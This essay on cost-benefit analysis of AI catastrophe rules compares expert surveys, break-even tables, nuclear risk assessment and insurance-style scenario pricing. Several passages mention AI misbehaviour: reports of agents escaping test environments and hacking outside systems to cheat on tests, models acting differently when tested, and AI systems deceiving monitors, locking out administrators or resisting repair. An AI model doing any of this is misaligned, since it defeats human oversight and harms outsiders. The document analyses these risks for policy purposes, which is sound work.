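It remains uncertain how well various legal and policy measures would reduce the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. To identify the most promising ones, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, consulted 24 American experts on AI technology and policy. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Such a study collects informed opinions about which measures are promising, but does not measure how much a particular rule would lower the risk.

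Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, produces such numbers with an economic model. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among making its models more capable, making them safer and serving customers, while a regulator limits how much service customers lose. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial probability is lower.

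Both starting points are assumptions. In both cases the extra research also roughly halves the cumulative hazard (the risk added up over the whole period), so the two results show much the same modelled effect from different starting points. Gan built the model to compare ways of paying for safety research, and it is useful for that. But nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard in reality, so an agency cannot use the model to determine whether the halving would happen.

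A regulator cannot easily judge a rule by whether warning signs become rarer. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on which warning signs are best or which abilities could lead to loss of control, and no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also warns that models may behave differently in tests than in use, so a rule could improve test results without reducing the real risk.

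### Pricing accidents by analogy

Most AI failures are far from catastrophic, and analysts can price the smaller ones much as they price misuse. Brian Jackson and David Frelinger took this approach for RAND in *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (2025). RAND describes their report as a cost-benefit logic for considering "what must be true" for measures against AI risks to justify their costs. Break-even analysis uses the same reasoning. According to Jackson, they compared plausible AI failures with past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, and the costs ranged from millions of dollars to billions or more.

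Jackson expects such failures partly because of Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, which argues that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling leaves little spare time or capacity to catch an error before it causes the next. Companies are now adding AI agents, which are fast and unpredictable, to systems that already fit this description. If Perrow is right, accidents will recur, and analysts will eventually be able to count them.

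The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is one possible comparison. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, released an update that crashed its customers' Windows computers and left them unable to restart, so technicians had to repair them by hand. The failure disrupted airlines, private companies and infrastructure. Jackson cites estimates of more than $5 billion in costs for American firms and about $13 billion worldwide.

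The outage resembles a possible AI failure in ways that affect the size of the loss. The same software ran on a huge number of machines, had deep access to them and failed on all of them at about the same time. A bad update to a popular AI agent could cause the same kind of failure. The $13 billion loss is larger than any that AI systems are known to have caused by accident, and it would be about nine times the threshold for Bounded loss of control if an AI system had caused it. Yet Jackson places incidents of this size well below a national or global catastrophe, and the cheapest of the 12 loss-of-control scenarios that Stix and colleagues could price in the Apollo review would cost more than twice as much.

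The CrowdStrike outage also ended in a way that a loss of control might not. CrowdStrike withdrew the update, the crashed computers did no further harm, and nothing interfered with the repairs. An AI system outside human control might keep acting or lock administrators out, and each day would add to the loss. An analyst could try to allow for this by scaling up the outage's $13 billion loss. If ten times as many machines failed for ten times as long, and the loss grew in proportion to both, it would come to $1.3 trillion. But the hundredfold multiplier, which largely determines that result, is a guess.

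A second difficulty is that, as Jackson observes, AI incidents so far have mostly affected the people or organisations that caused them. A company that loses its own database because it gave an agent too much freedom already has a reason to be more careful, so an agency would struggle to name the market failure that a rule would correct. CrowdStrike's update mainly hurt other companies, which makes it a better precedent for accidents that might justify regulation. Jackson compares AI incidents to fires and warns that they may spread more widely in future, from one firm or country to others.

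Frequent small accidents could justify a rule without any catastrophe. A thousand incidents a year that each cost outsiders $1 million would cost them $1 billion in total, and a rule costing $100 million a year would break even by preventing a tenth of them. With that many cases, an agency could compare the number of incidents before and after the rule, as agencies do for road safety.

For a large research programme, the choice of analogue matters even more. According to *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026), a Society Speaks discussion page, a RAND study used break-even analysis to examine whether a major national investment in research on AI trustworthiness could be justified under various assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. The table shows how much a hypothetical $10 billion programme would have to lower the probability of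 a single event, over the whole period in which the research is useful, to break even. The calculation ignores discounting and every other benefit.

| Event | Loss | Required cut in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Outage on the scale of CrowdStrike's | $13bn | 77 points |
| Cheapest scenario in the Apollo review | $30bn | 33 points |
| Hypothetical larger disaster | $1,000bn | 1 point |
| Human extinction, at the review's figure | $550,000bn | 0.002 points |

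If the only benefit were preventing one outage like CrowdStrike's, the programme would have to turn a likely event into an unlikely one. In the last row of the table, almost any effect would be enough. Supporters of the programme can cite the last row and opponents the first, and an agency cannot determine from the historical record which row to use.

### Agents that left their tests

Some incidents in 2026 came closer to loss of control than a faulty update does. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* mentions reports, from a ten-week period that summer, of several AI agents that broke out of their test environments and hacked outside systems to cheat on their tests.

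Even a worrying incident of this kind may cause no loss for an analyst to record. For example, a model under test might submit malicious code to a real software project, only for the maintainers to reject it before anyone uses it.

An analyst could add up the hours people spent dealing with the incident, but that total would measure only the response to a near miss. The harm the code could have done depends on how many users it might have reached and what it would have done to their systems. If the testers had switched off some of the model's safeguards, the incident also would not show how often such incidents happen in everyday use.

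Engineers in other industries routinely learn from failures that do no damage. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by a former engineer in refining and chemicals, lists near-miss investigation among the tools of reliability engineering, along with failure statistics and probabilistic risk assessment. In a simple risk assessment, the engineer multiplies the frequency of an initial fault by the chance that each safeguard fails to stop it. If a valve sticks ten times a year, the alarm misses one such fault in a hundred, and the automatic shutdown also fails one time in a hundred, an accident will happen about once in a thousand years. Engineers can estimate this before any accident happens because stuck valves and missed alarms are common enough to count.

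Testers of AI models could do something similar by replaying the malicious-code scenario many times, with and without a safeguard. Comparing how often the AI model attacked in each case would directly measure whether the safeguard works, which neither Gan's model nor a survey of experts can do. The result would apply only to that AI model in that scenario.

Multiplying such measurements together is the harder step. The refinery calculation assumes that the alarm and the shutdown fail independently. If the shutdown always failed whenever the alarm did, there would be an accident every ten years instead of every thousand. Unlike a stuck valve, an AI system might try to defeat its safeguards, and one that can deceive the software monitoring it might also deceive the people who would order a shutdown. Measuring how often several safeguards fail at once therefore requires testing them together,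 because near misses can show only how often each one fails on its own.

### Are small failures evidence about large ones?

Some analysts put all AI failures on a single scale. CNAS (2024) distinguishes emergencies, catastrophes and existential risks by how far they exceed governments' ability to respond, and defines existential risks as those that would overwhelm every state. Jackson also describes a spectrum from great abundance to extinction, with many outcomes in between.

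If severity is continuous, analysts can extrapolate from small incidents to large ones. Suppose that 100 incidents a year each cost more than $1 million, and that incidents become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in cost. An incident costing more than $10 billion would happen about once a century, and one costing more than $1 trillion about once in 10,000 years. These estimates are very sensitive to the rate of decline. If incidents become only five times rarer at each step, a trillion-dollar incident would happen about every 160 years. If they become twenty times rarer, it would happen about every 640,000 years. A long record of small incidents could establish the rate of decline among them, but analysts would still have to assume that the same rate holds for losses a million times larger.

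The opposing argument is that an extreme loss of control would be a different kind of event. After the coding agent mistakenly wiped the database, people stepped in without resistance. In the extreme case, the system would be capable enough to stop them from doing so. Every small incident on record ended because some means of correction worked, so the record doesn't show what happens when they all fail. Somani and colleagues give a reason to expect such a threshold, since containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

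On this view, a falling number of small accidents could be misleading. More reliable models would make fewer mistakes, so companies would give them more authority. The chance of a failure that nobody could contain might then stay the same or rise while the accident statistics improved.

The Apollo review does not settle whether extinction would be a separate kind of event from lesser losses of control. Its four extinction scenarios lie well apart from most of the others, which might suggest that it would be, but Stix and colleagues suggest that there may just be few ways to reach such an outcome. They also think it plausible that one degree of loss of control could cascade into another, and that some contained Deviations may be early warnings of worse.

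The case for a continuous scale is strongest for accidents about as large as the CrowdStrike outage. Their cost depends mostly on how many machines fail and how long repairs take, and past outages provide evidence about both. The case is much weaker for extinction, where the loss depends on whether people can regain control. The incidents of 2026 somewhat weaken the argument against such a scale, because they show that AI systems can act against outsiders while people can still stop them. Researchers can therefore study events far smaller than a catastrophe to learn at least part of what would make the extreme case dangerous.

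An agency could reasonably use the CrowdStrike figures to value a rule requiring companies to release updates to AI agents in stages, so that a fault reaches a few machines before it reaches millions. For a rule meant to prevent extinction, those figures would leave out most of the benefit, and the agency could not estimate the missing amount by collecting data on more outages.

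## Estimating probability and damage for events that have not happened

When an agency has no past event to study, it can ask experts for a probability, calculate one from smaller failures that do happen, or have insurers estimate the cost of a hypothetical disaster. Nuclear regulators and insurers have used these methods for decades, and researchers have begun to try them for AI.

### Asking experts

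Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk for a project at MIT. The survey used the Delphi method, with three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how severe they expected the harm to be by late 2030. They did this once assuming that current practice continues, and once assuming that companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The probability of catastrophe is the average number of points participants gave to the catastrophic level.

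Under current practice, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, defined as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as a global collapse of democracy.

The list does not include loss of control. The nearest category is AI misalignment, in which AI systems act against human goals or values. This is slightly different, since people may still be able to stop a misaligned system.

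| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030, current practice | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |

A 17 percent probability over five years is about 3.7 percent a year if the risk is the same each year. An agency could not simply put that figure into the net-benefit formula, because the definition of catastrophe covers losses of very different sizes. At $10 million per life, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, a hundred times the $100 billion threshold for financial loss. Lowering the five-year probability by 8 percentage points is worth $1.6 billion a year if the catastrophe costs $100 billion, and $160 billion a year if it kills a million people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds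 may not be equivalent and that participants may have had different harms in mind.

The agency also cannot add the probabilities together to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, which the survey did not cover. That chance would be 85 percent or more if the 18 risks were independent, but it might be little higher than the 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities alone if the risks tended to occur together.

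Some of the answers look too high. Even with mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5 percent for every risk on the list, including exposure to toxic content and AI systems that work less well for some groups of people. People who divide 100 points among five boxes tend to put a few in each, which may have inflated the estimates for catastrophe, the top level.

The choice of participants probably pushed the figures up as well. Only 20 percent of the 826 invitations the team could track led to a completed survey. Other participants volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. Participants also rated only the risks they specialised in, and people who dismiss a risk such as misalignment rarely specialise in it. Nobody had checked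 whether these specialists were good at forecasting.

### Forecasters with lower estimates

According to Saeri and colleagues, forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 percent. Much of the gap between those figures and 17 percent may come from the definition of catastrophe, because one tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths. If disasters become five times rarer with each tenfold rise in deaths, one that kills 800 million people is about 100 times rarer than one that kills a million. A 17 percent chance of the smaller disaster would then imply a 0.16 percent chance of the larger one, which is within the tournaments' range.

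People also disagree when they answer the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 participants with opposing views. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mainly "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.12 percent, a figure about 170 times lower. The participants worked together to find events before 2030 that would change their minds, but neither group moved far towards the other.

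If an agency averaged the two groups' estimates of 20 percent and 0.12 percent, it would get about 10 percent with the ordinary average and 1.5 percent with the geometric mean, which analysts often use for numbers that differ by large factors. The choice of average could determine whether a rule passes a cost-benefit test.

Past accuracy does not show which group to believe. The institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 superforecasters and specialists, and later scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both underestimated AI progress. Specialists had given probabilities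 of 21 to 44 percent to the scores that language models went on to achieve on three tests, and superforecasters had given 7 to 20 percent. A sceptic whose low estimate of the danger depended on slow progress now has a reason to raise it, although forecasters can misjudge test scores without misjudging danger.

A better survey would separate the speed of AI progress from the danger at a given level of capability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters answered many of the questions for specified scenarios of AI progress. An agency could use the answers for the scenario that matches its baseline, and participants who disagree about the speed of progress could still agree about the danger in each scenario.

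### Asking whether a rule would work

Most surveys focus on how likely a disaster is and provide little information about how much a rule would reduce the risk. The fall from 17 to 9 percent for misalignment reflects mitigations that participants had to imagine for themselves, so it can't be attributed to any particular rule. Participants also had to assume that the mitigations were cost-effective, which is what an impact assessment is supposed to find out.

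In a RAND Delphi study that Romanosky and colleagues carried out in January and February 2025 and published in March 2026, 24 American experts directly assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures. They were not very hopeful about most of them and grew more doubtful about feasibility from round to round. They found voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks most promising. They rated mandatory standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions on particular actors worst.

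The 76 specialists who assessed 27 measures for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) were much more positive, and considered many of the measures both effective and technically feasible. The two results are compatible, because a safety measure that works can still have little chance of getting through Congress. The RAND participants thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years.

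An agency that has proposed a rule needs to know what effect the rule would have if adopted. The survey of 76 specialists comes closer to measuring this, but a rating of "effective" cannot be entered into a formula. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey on engineered epidemics produced a usable number by comparing the yearly risk with and without safeguards. A similar survey on loss of control would have to name the rule, the event and the period.

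### Building a probability from parts

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to know how often a nuclear power plant would melt down. No large commercial reactor had melted down, although some small experimental ones had suffered serious accidents. The commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead a study. His team published the Reactor Safety Study, better known as WASH-1400, in 1975.

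Rasmussen's team examined two nuclear plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. They drew event trees, which begin with a mishap such as a burst pipe and branch each time a safety system works or fails. They estimated the probability at each branch using fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to the valves, pumps, wires and human errors that could cause it. Engineers had records of how often valves and pumps fail in reactors and other industries. Where records were lacking, as they often were for human error, the team used judgement.

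The table follows one sequence of the kind that the team studied, with invented numbers.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above |
|---|---|
| The plant loses outside electricity | 0.2 a year |
| The first emergency generator fails | 0.05 |
| The second emergency generator fails | 0.2 |
| The steam-driven cooling pump fails | 0.05 |
| Nobody restores power in time | 0.2 |
| **The core melts** | **0.00002 a year, or once in 50,000 years** |

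The second generator is as reliable as the first, but the two can fail together, like the refinery's alarm and shutdown. If the first has failed, perhaps because of bad fuel, the probability that the second also fails rises from 0.05 to 0.2. An analyst who used 0.05 for both generators would expect a meltdown only once in 200,000 years.

The team added up the probabilities of many accident sequences and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, with an upper bound of about once in 3,000. The method works only for sequences that someone has thought of. In March 1975, between the report's draft and final versions, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the cables. The fire disabled several safety systems at once. The team had not analysed fires in the draft and added a short estimate afterwards.

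In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The panel could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the work, withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

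By then, American commercial reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years. If the meltdown rate was one in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing one so soon was about 2 percent. At the upper bound, it was about 12 percent. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, so the early accident looks partly like bad luck.

The worldwide record is worse. Counting Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima, five cores have melted in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. That rate is five times the central estimate and just inside the upper bound, though the comparison is not entirely fair because Chernobyl's design was very different from the two that Rasmussen studied. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside electricity, and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the emergency generators.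 If a flood that disables everything comes once in 1,000 years, it would melt the core fifty times as often as the whole sequence in the table.

WASH-1400 was more successful at ranking dangers. Regulators had worried mostly about the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the study gave more weight to small leaks and operators' mistakes, both of which played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island. In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to be able to survive a loss of all normal and emergency alternating current. Its analysts used models like the study's to estimate how much the rule would reduce the frequency of meltdowns, and compared that benefit with the cost. No American plant had melted down in this way, so an agency has already used a numerical estimate of benefit to justify a rule against an unprecedented accident.

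### Chains of steps for AI

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith produced the best-known chain of probability estimates for loss of control in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It covers the period up to 2070.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above |
|---|---|
| Developers can build AI systems that plan and act strategically in the world | 65% |
| Developers have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
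| It is much harder to build safe ones than attractive but unsafe ones | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 percent, and Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10 percent. The product of the first four may be more useful for an impact assessment than the product of all six. It gives a 14 percent chance of at least $1 trillion in damage by 2070, which an agency could use without putting a price on extinction.

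Small changes in the probabilities of the steps make a large difference to the total. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten points would bring the total to 12 percent, and lowering each by ten points would bring it to 1.8 percent. Reviewers who filled in the same steps reached totals from far below 1 percent to more than 75 percent. A long chain can also make the estimate too low, because every added step lowers the product and the author may forget other routes to the same disaster.

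Carlsmith's chain resembles Rasmussen's, but Rasmussen's relied mainly on maintenance records, and no comparable record exists for a step such as "systems seek power". Each of Carlsmith's numbers is therefore a judgement, which makes the chain an expert survey broken into parts. The breakdown is still useful because two readers who disagree about the total can find the step that divides them, and some steps may be testable.

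Righetti's model of an engineered epidemic is a similar chain for misuse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps paths from hazard to harm for six risks, including sudden and gradual loss of control. For biological weapons, the hazard is a capable model, the event is the release of a pathogen and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin deliberately assigns no probabilities to the paths, which are meant to show where someone could intervene. An agency could build a fault tree from them if it had probabilities for the steps.

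Chin also separates harms that follow a direct chain of causes from those that come from feedback and unforeseen interactions. Traditional methods suit the first kind. For the second, Chin suggests systems-theoretic process analysis, in which engineers look for unsafe interactions between parts that may all be working as designed. This can reveal dangers that a fault tree misses, but it does not produce a probability.

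### Pricing invented disasters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter et al., 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has yet imagined. The third group goes beyond Knightian uncertainty, in which people can at least name the outcomes. The paper's aim is to help people imagine these events before they occur.

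The procedure works in rounds. An agency writes a detailed story of a disaster, and a separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency combines their estimates with those for past events, publishes the result and writes another story. The agency stops when another round no longer seems worth its cost.

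To combine the estimates, Carpenter and colleagues use a standard formula from insurance, the compound Poisson sum:

**X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t), or X(t) = ΣZᵢ for short**

N(t) is the number of disasters up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Both are random. "Poisson" means that disasters arrive independently at a steady average rate, and "compound" means that each causes a loss of its own size. The average total loss is the number of disasters expected per year, times the average loss per disaster, times the number of years.

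An estimate based only on the historical record leaves out every kind of disaster that has not happened yet. Suppose a disaster costs $1 trillion and strikes once in 1,000 years on average, for an expected loss of $1 billion a year. A fifty-year record will contain no such disaster 95 percent of the time, and the analyst will then estimate the loss at zero. In the other 5 percent of cases, the record will usually contain one, and the analyst will estimate the loss at $20 billion a year, 20 times the true figure. These errors would cancel out over many histories, but an agency has only one, and no catastrophic loss of control over AI has occurred in it so far.

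In the paper's terms, an analyst who does not speculate systematically still notices some share π of the imagined risk. The analyst's estimate is therefore too low by (1 − π) times the expected loss from imagined events. It also understates how much losses can vary from year to year.

The US Treasury already runs part of this procedure through its terrorism-insurance programme, under which the government shares insurers' losses from a large attack. The Treasury sends insurers scenarios such as a car bomb in Atlanta. The 2024 request specified the street corner, the hour, 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of caesium-137 and a wind that carries the dust about ten kilometres north-east. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' compensation. This detail lets them look up which of their customers are inside the zone.

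The request covers only the size of each loss (the Zs in the formula), not the number of events, N(t). The insurers' totals also leave out uninsured losses and most of the value of any lives lost. For AI, even the size of the loss would be harder to estimate than in Atlanta, because an insurer would have to know which customers run a particular AI agent and what the agent has permission to do. Few insurers are likely to have that information.

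### An invented example

Carpenter and colleagues outline a scenario in which an attacker uses AI to plan a nerve-agent attack on the New York subway, but they do not price it. All figures in the following example are invented. Underwriters price three scenarios in which people lose control of AI, then price them again assuming a rule requires companies to release AI agents in stages and keep a tested way to shut them down.

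| Event | How often, without the rule | Loss per event | Expected yearly loss without the rule | Expected yearly loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents of a kind already on record | Every 2 years | $2bn | $1bn | $1bn |
| A faulty update makes a popular agent delete its users' data | Every 20 years | $50bn | $2.5bn | $0.5bn |
| Agents copy themselves across many companies' servers | Every 200 years | $400bn | $2bn | $1bn |
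| An AI system disables a national power grid and resists repair | Every 1,000 years | $3,000bn | $3bn | $3bn |
| **Total** | | | **$8.5bn** | **$5.5bn** |

Past events alone imply an expected harm of $1 billion a year. An analyst who casually counts a fifth of the risk from imagined scenarios gets $2.5 billion, which is $6 billion less than the full total of $8.5 billion. Estimating the scenarios' damage both with and without the rule also shows the rule's effect, which surveys tend to omit. In this example, the rule is worth $3 billion a year.

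The rule's benefit is less uncertain than the total. If the grid disaster were ten times as frequent, the total would rise to $35.5 billion, but the benefit would stay at $3 billion because the rule does nothing to prevent that disaster. The benefit of a rule aimed mainly at the grid disaster would depend heavily on the disaster's frequency.

The example also shows a limit of the claim that the record is biased low. Carpenter and colleagues measure the bias against the estimate that speculation produces, which may itself be wrong. If the underwriters' figures for the imagined events were ten times too high, the true total would be $1.75 billion, and the analyst who never speculated would be closer to it. Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero, which nobody can check for a disaster that has not happened.

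Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to guard against exaggeration, because an underwriter with no stake in a frightening story can give it a very low frequency. This depends on underwriters becoming more sceptical as the stories become more extreme, as the model assumes. Vivid detail often makes people less sceptical, because each added detail can make a story more believable even though it makes the story less probable. The exact bombing at the exact corner in Atlanta will almost certainly never happen, so underwriters would have to price the whole class of attacks it represents. If two stories represent overlapping classes, the agency will count some losses twice.

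Assuming that disasters occur independently and at a steady rate is another simplification. Carpenter and colleagues note that one attack may set off others, and that a misaligned AI system might deliberately choose a scenario that people have not prepared for. They therefore suggest keeping some of the scenarios secret.

### What an impact assessment could accept

American agencies are already allowed to use expert judgement. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 suggests using it, including through Delphi studies, in formal analyses of uncertainty. In 2006 the Environmental Protection Agency interviewed twelve experts about how many deaths fine particles in the air cause, and its analysis of a new air-quality standard reported the results for each expert separately. Those experts were interpreting large studies of actual deaths. Experts on loss of control over AI have no comparable evidence,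 so an agency would need other grounds for trusting their estimates.

One way to judge experts' forecasts is to test the experts. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method in which experts also answer questions whose answers the analyst already knows, and the analyst gives more weight to those who do well. For AI, the test could use questions that resolve within a year or two, such as how often a new model gets past a particular safeguard. Poor results would be a reason to discount an expert's forecast of a catastrophe, though good results would not prove that the expert can predict one.

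An estimate built from a chain of steps becomes more credible as measurements replace guesses, even if only some of the steps can ever be measured. The agency should also say which steps are still guesses and show how changing them affects the result. The commission's early trouble with WASH-1400 came largely from ranges that were too narrow and a summary that overstated confidence in the results.

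Secrecy would cause a different problem, because the public can normally comment on the analysis behind an American rule, and a court may ask to see the reasoning. An agency could publish the frequencies and losses and withhold operational details, but it could hardly rely on a scenario that nobody outside the agency had been able to question.

Experts may still disagree about the probability of a disaster by a factor of a hundred or more. Whether that matters depends on the cost of the rule. Suppose one panel puts the yearly probability of a $10 trillion disaster at 3 percent and another puts it at 0.01 percent. A rule costing $100 million a year breaks even if it lowers the probability by 0.001 percentage points, which is a tenth of the risk even on the second panel's estimate. A rule costing $10 billion a year must lower it by 0.1 percentage points. That is a thirtieth of the first panel's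 estimate but ten times the second's, so the agency would have to decide which panel to believe.

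## Putting a price on extinction-level harm

The simplest way to price a risk of human extinction is to treat it as a risk of death to each person now alive. At $10 million per statistical life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of American output (about $85,000 a person). People would pay this only once, to protect all the years they have left. Spread over the ten or twenty years in which the danger might arise, the payment comes to between 6 and 12 percent of output a year.

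That is the value of removing the whole risk, and a rule that removes part of it is worth proportionally less.

### How much of GDP?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) builds an economic model around this calculation. Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Americans in effect spent about 4 percent of GDP to avoid that risk by giving up economic activity. Many experts think AI will pose at least as large a risk over the next decade. Jones doesn't press the comparison, because the pandemic was fairly short and there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

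In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk for a period of several years. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or does not. Spending *x* lowers the probability of extinction to:

**δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)**

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and α is how quickly spending removes that share. Each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, so people should keep spending until the last dollar buys risk reduction worth a dollar.

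Jones's central case assumes a 1 percent risk, half of which is removable, and a period of ten years. It also assumes that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, that a life is worth $10 million, and that people not yet born get no weight. The table shows how much Americans should spend under these assumptions, and how that amount changes when one assumption is changed at a time.

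| Assumption | Share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Central case | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after twenty years | 10.2% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive today | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values, including a risk between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent.

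The zeros arise when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones approximates this condition as:

**effectiveness × years of spending × value of the removable risk < 1**

In the central case, effectiveness is 0.5 and people spend for ten years. Removing the half percentage point of risk that spending can eliminate is worth about 0.6 of a year's GDP, because Jones allows for people having fewer years left when the danger arrives. The product of these three numbers is 3, so spending is worthwhile. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and people should spend nothing. They should also spend nothing if the risk were 0.1 percent. Most cases where people should spend nothing therefore combine a small risk with low effectiveness.

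### A problem with the arithmetic

These results are too large to be consistent with the calculation they start from. Jones values removing all of the removable risk at 60 percent of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158 percent of one year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk.

The cause appears to be the "years of spending" in the condition above. The model in the March 2025 draft counts the effect of ten years' spending but only one year's lost consumption. With all ten years of cost included, the product falls from 3 to 0.3, or to about 0.4 without the approximation. The first dollar then buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the right amount to spend is zero in the central case and would be zero in most of the random runs. That removes the support for the 8 percent average and for the conclusion that spending at least 1 percent of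 GDP is usually justified, which Jones kept in the abstract of the published chapter.

The $100,000 calculation still holds. By the same reasoning, spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years, or about $8,500 a person, breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.085 percentage points, with each life valued at $10 million. Jones's central assumptions imply a reduction of only 0.034 points. But they also imply that spending $29 trillion, a whole year's output, would lower the risk by only a quarter of a point, and nobody has evidence for that estimate. Someone who thinks the money would be three times as effective as Jones assumes should favour the spending.

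### An argument from people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports far more spending on preventing catastrophes, even if it gives no weight to future generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They rely on a list of specific measures instead of a general assumption about what money can buy.

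They use the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. They propose reducing these risks with a package that includes vaccine research, a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater, arms-control measures and AI safety research.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Risk of a global catastrophe in the next century | 17% |
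| Risk in the next decade | 1.85% |
| An average American's risk of dying in one in that decade | About 1% |
| Cost of the package over the decade | Less than $400bn |
| Reduction in the decade's risk | 0.1 points |
| American lives saved, on average | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1,270bn |
| Value after ten years' discounting at 7% | $646bn |
| Part of that value going to Americans alive today (80%) | $517bn |

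Most of these choices lower the package's estimated ratio of benefits to costs. Shulman and Thornley take the lowest value of life in the Transportation Department's range and the higher of the two official discount rates. They also assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only at the end. With a value of $11.8 million per life, a 3 percent rate and a reduction of 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

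The weak point is the assumed reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large number of worlds like ours, and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar and acknowledge that they don't fully defend it. If the true reduction were below 0.06 percentage points, the package would fail their first test. Their assumption is also much more optimistic than Jones's. In his central case, spending $400 billion on AI risk would lower it by about 0.005 percentage points.

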